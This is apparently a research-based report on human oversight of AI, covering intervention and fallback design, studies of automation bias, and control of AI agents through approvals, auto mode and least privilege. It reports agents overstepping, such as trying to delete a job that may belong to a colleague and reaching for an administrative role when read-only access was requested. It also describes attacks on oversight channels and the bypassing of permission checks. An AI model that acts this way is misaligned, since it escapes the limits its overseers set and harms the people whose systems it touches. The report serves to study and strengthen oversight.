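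This calculation assumes the office picks files at random. Sterz and colleagues discuss software that preselects outputs for review, for example by setting aside applicants whom the hiring system clearly assessed fairly. Good preselection could put most of the errors among the 90 files people see. But the office then relies on the selection software as well, and no person sees an error that both systems miss. The reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the files the software sets aside.

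### Override, restrict or stop

The operator needs a working means of intervention that suits the problem. For a factory robot, Sterz and colleagues suggest a stop button or manual controls. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system. A stop button may be broken, or the organisation may routinely ignore what the overseer does. An official could cancel a payment stop on her screen, and the nightly update could then reinstate it.

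A means of intervention can also be too crude. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, a benefits office that can only switch off its whole model would have to stop it everywhere to contain a fault in a single region.

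*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) explains that people avoid emergency stops, even ones that work, because halting and restarting a process takes time and money. Sterz and colleagues would still count such a stop as a real option. That is right as a matter of definition, but an organisation shouldn't rely on anyone using it. *Intervenability* proposes a button that briefly interrupts the automation, which then resumes by itself and signals that it has done so. This also helps when people would otherwise switch off an automatic assistant and forget to switch it back on. But automatic resumption would be dangerous if the fault were still there, so a serious fault still calls for a full stop.

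### Safe fallback and repair

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An escalator that stops suddenly can injure its riders. Perez describes process plants where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the equipment down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others on the network. A safe fallback is the condition designers choose for the system to enter when someone stops it or takes over.

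For a benefits office, the fallback might be to keep paying current claimants while staff decide urgent new claims by hand. This fails if the office has dismissed the staff who knew how to decide claims by hand, or if nobody can find the paper forms. Handing control to a person isn't a safe fallback if she isn't ready to take over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a driver may lose awareness of the traffic, and even her driving skills, if the car normally drives itself.

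The organisation should also decide beforehand who may restart the system and on what evidence. Otherwise, a manager under pressure may restart it before anyone has found the fault. After the June order, Anthropic trained a classifier, a model that screens requests, to block the known way around its safeguards. Access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully set out when operation may resume.

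Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about harmful outputs that people have acted on or that have spread to other systems. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes detect fraud in time to reverse the transaction. They say the main limit on this kind of correction is whether anyone can reverse the action or sufficiently reduce its consequences.

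To repair the damage from a faulty model, a benefits office would need a list of every claimant it affected, the money and authority to pay them back, and a way to correct any records sent to other agencies. The office can't repair the damage properly if it doesn't know which version of the model handled which claim. The correction may also come too late, since repaying the benefit will not return a flat to a family that has been evicted. When an organisation can repair less of the harm, it has to rely more on limits and delays that prevent it.

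### Sterz and colleagues' four conditions

The requirements so far mostly concern the system and the organisation. Sterz and colleagues instead start from the person. They drew up the four conditions that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts, and they consider an overseer effective if and only if she meets all of them:

- **Causal power:** she can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects, especially to the risk.
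- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what she can do and what would follow.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she handles the risk, and they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". It follows that an operator whose stop button doesn't work isn't morally responsible for failing to stop the system, even if stopping it is her job. People in such a position may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants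 with a meaningful choice.

Most of the operational requirements support causal power or epistemic access. Authority and a working means of intervention give the operator causal power, and so does a safe fallback, because a stop that causes another accident doesn't reduce the risk. Limits, signals and understanding give her epistemic access. Time affects both. If she has only seconds to read a warning, she may not understand it, and if she has only a split second to override an output, she may be unable to press the button in time.

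Meeting those requirements doesn't guarantee that the person has self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. She could have a clear screen, full authority and a perfect stop button and still miss an emergency. They also describe a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring while inviting only the best candidates. Her two duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper.

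Employers can influence both conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* links self-control to stimulating work and the overseer's autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, but says designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions or conflicting interests. An organisation could address some of these problems by shortening shifts or giving conflicting duties to different people.

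Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because this varies with the situation. Their account therefore applies widely but is hard to test directly. An auditor can't measure whether someone has sufficient causal power, but she can check whether a cancelled order reaches the bank within four hours. Operational requirements like this one are easier to inspect, while the four conditions help auditors remember to look at the person doing the job.

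### Protecting the oversight channel

An attacker who wants to misuse an AI system may target the people who oversee it or the equipment they use. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight creates a new attack surface, meaning more points at which someone could attack. They use standard security analysis to look for ways to undermine each of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. In general terms, false information would undermine an overseer's epistemic access, and blocking her commands would remove her causal power. Threatening her could take away her self-control, and bribery could corrupt her intentions.

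The organisation therefore has to protect the operator, the signals that reach her and the commands she sends. Ditz and colleagues discuss familiar defences such as encryption, monitoring for intruders, staff training and simulated attacks. They analysed a general model of oversight and did not measure attacks on real systems, so their work shows where to look for weaknesses but not how common attacks are.

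Security can conflict with the need for speed. If an operator must pass three identity checks to stop a system, an intruder will find it harder to trigger a false stop, but the operator may also act too late. It may make sense to let staff pause a system easily and to require stronger checks before anyone restarts it or loosens its limits. This works only where a false pause does little harm.

### Testing control before it is needed

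An organisation can use a timed stop drill to test its arrangements before an emergency happens. Someone simulates a fault without telling the operator exactly when it will happen, and an observer times how long she takes to detect it, understand it, decide what to do and stop the system. The observer should time each step separately, because the total won't show whether a delay came from a slow alert or from a manager who didn't answer the phone. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual expert is on holiday. Each drill should continue until the fallback is running, and then test the restart.

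To test whether reviewers notice mistakes, a manager might add 50 files with known errors to the review queue over a month. If the reviewers catch 40 of them, their detection rate for those errors is 80%. The office can use this rate in the calculation of coverage, detection and remediation. Someone has to remove the planted files before they affect a real claimant. The rate may also be too high, because managers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about.

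To check an override, a tester should follow it through to its effect. She might cancel an order on a test account, confirm that the bank received the cancellation, and check the next morning that the nightly update hasn't reversed it. Testing on a copy of the system is safer, but it can't prove that the button on the real one works. The office therefore needs to test the real system at least occasionally, when an interruption would do little harm.

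*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns legal requirements into a list of checks. An assessor confirms, for example, that an operator can take control at any time and that the system hands over to a person if it fails. Other checks cover stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and introducing faults in a realistic environment to see how the system responds.

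Buscemi and colleagues divide the checks into "controls", which concern processes and safeguards, and "tests", which measure how the system behaves. All the checks under human agency and oversight are controls, including manual override and handover to a person. An assessor might therefore accept a written procedure as evidence that an override exists, which would be too weak because a broken button can have the same documentation as a working one. They describe controls and tests as complementary, so their scheme leaves an assessor free to try the override as well.

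Langer, Dachselt and colleagues conclude in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating and improving it. They propose measuring how well overseers detect and override errors, whether they follow the agreed procedures, and how outcomes develop over the long term.

A change in the system or its use calls for a new assessment. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. That arrangement no longer works if the car starts carrying children. Another car might respond to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. If its owner starts using it for deliveries with nobody inside, it could wait unnoticed. A heavier workload can also weaken control, even if the software stays the same. If the three reviewers' workload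 doubles from 600 to 1,200 decisions an hour, they can check only 7.5% of them.

### Documentation and maturity

Manheim and Homewood offer a template with seven fields for recording each method of oversight or control. The table applies it to the invented benefits office.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight / control | Name or short description of the method | Four-day hold on orders to stop payments |
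| Time-scope and type | Before, during or after operation, and the kind of control or oversight | During operation; human control |
| Purpose / risks mitigated | The risks from the organisation's risk register that it addresses | The model wrongly stops a payment |
| Human involvement | What people do | A duty officer reads the daily report and can cancel orders |
| Feasibility conditions | Assumptions that have to hold for the method to work | The bank waits 96 hours; an officer is on duty every day |
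| Failure modes | How the method can fail or leave risks unaddressed | The report is late; the officer's login has expired |
| Review plan | How and when the organisation reviews the method | Drill every three months and after each model update |

The fields for feasibility conditions and failure modes in Manheim and Homewood's template are especially useful, because an organisation filling them in has to write down what would have to go wrong for control to fail. Manheim and Homewood also want the organisation to specify how fast each failure would happen, how severe it would be and how easily people could detect it. The template has no separate fields for these details or for the operator's authority, so an organisation would do well to add them.

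Gaube and colleagues' longer template describes the task that the AI system performs, the people and technology that oversee it, and the process from monitoring to intervention. It explicitly covers the overseers' authority, such as their ability to halt the system. The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two officially appointed overseers might each leave the work to the other. This shows that the template can uncover a problem on paper, but the team did not compare organisations that used it with others that didn't.

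Manheim and Homewood also provide a maturity model, adapted from one that Microsoft researchers developed for responsible AI. It has five levels:

1. The team has not defined its risks, does not measure its methods and publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood would treat any controls it has as "safety-washing", which gives false assurance.
2. The team publicises some safety measures but has a patchy view of the risks, and its methods miss important ones.
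3. The team correctly and publicly matches risks to methods, but has no complete process for monitoring all the important risks.
4. The team also analyses trade-offs and publishes its measures along with the model, but covers only some stages of the system's life, or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. The team addresses all the appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its measures before even internal use, and watches for new risks and uses.

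The model rates organisations higher for openness, which lets outsiders check their claims. But none of the five descriptions requires a stop drill or a minimum detection rate, so a company with excellent public documents might reach a high level without ever having timed a stop. A hospital could not get past level 1 if it published nothing, even if it practised shutdowns every month. An auditor who wants to know whether people can control the system should therefore ask for the drill times and planted-error test results as well as the maturity level.

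## How well do people catch and correct AI errors?

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. Researchers have tested three of them in experiments: that overseers have the authority to decide, that a person and a machine do better together, and that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS mostly illustrates each assumption with a single case or study, so larger experiments and meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, are a better test.

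### Two kinds of mistake

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a right one. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to her work, which psychologists also use to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. A radar operator who reports every flicker misses no aircraft but raises many false alarms. Likewise, an overseer who only becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also override more right outputs. She has to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones to reduce both kinds of mistake.

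Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, leads overseers to miss errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it. People can also reject good advice because they distrust automation.

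In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. An overseer who checks them all corrects 120 of the errors (60%) and misses 80. She also overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 490 new mistakes. The total is 570 mistakes, compared with 200 without her.

This overseer has some skill, since she is twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so even with a low rate of false alarms, she overrides more right outputs than wrong ones. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time. All the figures are invented.

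| Change | Errors left in place | Right outputs overridden | Total mistakes | Mistakes with no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 490 | **570** | 200 |
| She catches every error | 0 | 490 | **490** | 200 |
| She overrides only 1% of right outputs | 80 | 98 | **178** | 200 |
| The system is wrong in 10% of cases | 400 | 450 | **850** | 1,000 |
| She reviews only 1,000 suspicious cases, which contain 160 of the errors | 104 | 42 | **146** | 200 |
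| A colleague checks her overrides, rejecting 80% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the correct ones | 92 | 98 | **190** | 200 |

Oversight reduces the number of mistakes only if the overseer corrects more outputs than she spoils:

**catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > false override rate × share of outputs that are right**

If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and an overseer catches 60% of its errors, she improves the result only if she wrongly overrides less than about 1.2% of its correct outputs. If she still catches 60% of errors but wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, she improves the result only if the system is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. An overseer can therefore be useful when an organisation first installs a system and harmful after the provider has improved it, even if she works in the same way.

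Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. In the original example she prevents 120 errors but makes 490 wrong overrides, which is worth it if an uncorrected error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. This could easily be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may be fatal and a false alarm may mean another scan.

### Is authority enough?

The EDPS warns that overseers often lack in practice the authority they have on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

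Removing these obstacles would not be enough, because people who are free to disagree with an AI system often follow it anyway. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of a simulated language model. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one race. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

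The experiment used simulated recommendations, so it does not show how biased real hiring software is. But it does make human review less reassuring as a safeguard. In a survey HCAMag also cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

Doctors with relevant training also follow bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

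The physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians in the flawed-advice group still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. Some of them may have been right because they never looked at the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm done by errors in the advice but cannot show whether physicians would do better without AI.

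Experience does not seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and a few other studies of experts found only weak signs of it. Experiments with Mechanical Turk workers therefore probably exaggerate how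 often professionals defer to software. But the Pakistani trial and the mammogram study found automation bias in doctors judging medical cases, so expertise doesn't fully prevent it.

An overseer may also notice that an output is unfair and let it stand. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, some working with an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with one that was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Better detection would not have helped, because the problem was the professionals' priorities.

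### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, human judgement and machine consistency have not complemented each other in the experiments conducted so far. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

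Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Losses occurred in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. Most oversight consists of decision tasks, because the overseer accepts or rejects an output. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

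The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team had tested both situations with the same kind of interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
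| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On its own, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases in both tasks. People working with it made 17 fewer errors than that on the birds but four more on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. On the reviews, people scored only 55% by themselves, when guessing would have given about 50%, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

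Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it, which makes oversight difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, and Sterz and colleagues note that it is typical of some areas of AI-based medical diagnosis.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins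 of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of what will happen in any particular workplace. Average performance is also a poor measure of how well people prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers the accuracy of routine decisions might still be worth having if she stops one catastrophic output a year.

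### Do explanations help?

Explanations could help an overseer if they exposed the faulty reasoning behind wrong outputs, but they can also make those outputs more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients did significantly worse when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, showing people the inner workings of a model made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

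The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis, while people gained more from AI that gave explanations in the 2026 one. But the 2026 finding compares people using AI with people working alone, so it does not test whether they catch the AI's mistakes. If an AI system is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers will raise their average score and also lead them to accept more errors. The researchers also did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

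Later in the same paper, the EDPS recommends explainable systems, even though it lists the benefit of explanations among the assumptions it doubts. It cites research from 2023 suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation helps if checking it is easier than solving the whole problem, as when a system highlights the contract clause it relied on. A fluent paragraph about why a patient needs a certain drug gives a doctor much less to check.

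### When people improve the outcome

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff were able to override many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores calls about possible child neglect, according to an evaluation that Green cites. Together with the bird images, this suggests that oversight works best when the overseer knows something the system does not, or is better at the task.

Giving overseers an independent warning can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each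 case's rating from the ratings of three different language models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

The true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. The warning also came from other AI systems. If all of them make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong diagnosis, and the physician may trust that diagnosis more than she would have without the light.

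Research on training is mixed. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. The EDPS cites research in which trainees who had seen the system fail became less prone to the bias. The Pakistani physicians' course might have protected them better if it had included many wrong diagnoses for them to find, but the trial did not test this.

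People pay less attention when errors are rare. Some security screeners who X-ray bags therefore use Threat Image Projection, software that adds fake weapons to the images at unpredictable times. Screeners find out immediately whether they caught or missed each one. This keeps them alert and measures their catch rate.

The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can decide without knowing what the other decided. Independent review better prevents the first opinion from influencing the second, but it will still fail if both reviewers have seen the same persuasive AI output.

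Another option is to divide the task between people and AI so that nobody has to check all of the machine's work. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results. A benefits office might use software to check the arithmetic on a claim and have an official decide whether the claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline.

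### What an override rate can show

Organisations often count how many outputs their staff override because the number is easy to collect, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. For example, the EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers were rubber-stamping, or that the system was usually right.

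Suppose such a system were wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and officers overrode it 500 times. That 5% override rate could leave no mistakes, if they overrode exactly the wrong outputs, or 1,000, if they overrode only correct ones.

If an organisation knows its system's error rate from another source, it can use the override rate to set limits on how many errors staff caught and how many correct outputs they changed. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and staff override 0.5% of its outputs, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors. If they override 6.1%, as the overseer in the earlier example did, they have changed correct outputs in at least 4.1% of all cases, because only 2% were wrong. An override rate of zero over thousands of cases means that nobody is correcting anything, but the reason could be inattentive staff, an excellent system or a manager who has forbidden overrides.

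A high override rate isn't proof of good oversight either. Green describes evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which puts more people in jail. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some European and British guidance suggests that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. Green objects that an algorithm which needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn. A quota for disagreement would also encourage staff to reject correct outputs just to meet it.

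To find out whether overrides help, an organisation has to establish the right answer for random samples of both accepted and overridden outputs. This isn't always possible. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants read a language model's step-by-step reasoning, into which the researchers had sometimes inserted an error. They had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error or say they could not tell. The researchers could therefore score whether people noticed an error separately from whether they located it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants guessed the answer to a question before discussing it with a language model. The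 main test was whether they were then more accurate than the model alone, as an overseer must be to reduce the number of errors.

Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that regulators face a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments of this kind, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings.

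### Should rules rely on human review?

Green's critique is the best-known argument against relying on human oversight of government algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, which an agency can get around by having an official approve each one. Others tell officials to use their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official understands the algorithm, can override it and does not depend on it too much. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably. He therefore warns that such rules help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability.

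Green's evidence predates today's language models, but the newer trials mostly support his claim that people are unreliable overseers. The support is weaker if the claim is meant to cover all overseers, since experts sometimes catch errors and a well-designed warning can help. Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

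Some reasons for human review would remain even if it did not reduce errors. Green himself explains that public officials have discretion partly because no set of rules can anticipate everyone's circumstances. Many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Fair procedure also requires that people are told about a decision about them and can inspect and challenge it. A claimant who has lost her benefits may want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and change the decision, and she may accept a refusal more readily from an official who has listened.

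Dignity and the chance to contest a decision require a person who meets the claimant, considers facts that are not in the file and has the authority to act on them. Someone who clicks through 10,000 outputs does not provide either, but a person who hears only the few hundred cases in which someone objects might. Green warns that a right to review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An agency could reduce the burden by telling claimants about a decision before it takes effect and continuing to pay them until an official has heard their objection.

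These values can also count against human discretion. In the earlier example, the people affected by the overseer's 490 wrong overrides might feel that she had not respected their dignity. The judges who were harsher on Black defendants than on other defendants with the same risk score were using the discretion that is supposed to make decisions more humane. An agency that wants human review for reasons other than accuracy should still measure how many mistakes its reviewers add and whom those mistakes affect.

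## What does control require when AI agents act on their own?

The overseers in these experiments each had a finished output to judge, such as a diagnosis or a recommended candidate. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, with few or no human decisions between steps, so people have fewer chances to judge its work. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program may see nothing until it has read dozens of files, changed several of them, run commands and sent the result to a server.

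### What an agent changes

Most stretches of unsupervised work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

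An agent is more likely to make an error in a longer run. If it gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A person who sees only the result then has to find the error among 100 steps.

Actions that look sensible one at a time can also together produce a result nobody wanted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles email for the leader of a research group. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher considers supervising students one of her main duties, but no single refusal would have alerted her to the problem.

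Agents also act in systems that other people depend on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have belonged to a colleague.

Some actions that AI agents take can't be undone. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the actions, and could not see what happened afterwards in the customers' systems. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so the share could be higher in other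 fields.

Finally, an agent may delegate part of its task to other agents. The receiving agent may treat the instruction as if it came from the user, even if no person asked for the work. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when one agent delegates a task to another, and reviews what the second agent did before its results go back to the first.

### Why approving every action breaks down

The obvious way to control an agent is to make it ask before each action, as Claude Code originally did by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This could mean that people aren't paying attention or that nearly all the requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to disagree when the decision is larger.

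Anthropic also ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

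The researchers gave the same commands to "auto mode", a setting in which a separate AI model decides whether a risky action may go ahead. The totals that Anthropic reports give the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Adding the testers' judgement would have raised this only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They did even worse on these commands than on the others, although people are often expected to notice what software overlooks.

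Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default setting. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment. In an earlier evaluation, it found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The company says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

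Constant approval requests can also lead people to turn off permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore have less control than one that requires fewer approvals.

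Experienced users let the agent run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic plausibly sees this as a sign of active monitoring, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or make corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

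Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help, but people can't rely on them alone, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask.

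### Permissions, identities and credentials

If people can't approve every action, they have to restrict what the agent can do. In March 2026, companies, researchers and trade associations sent more than 80 substantive comments to NIST, which had asked how to secure AI agents. Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarise them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common recommendation combined isolation and controls during operation with "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

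At Anthropic, for example, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch, but if the agent's account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without detection.

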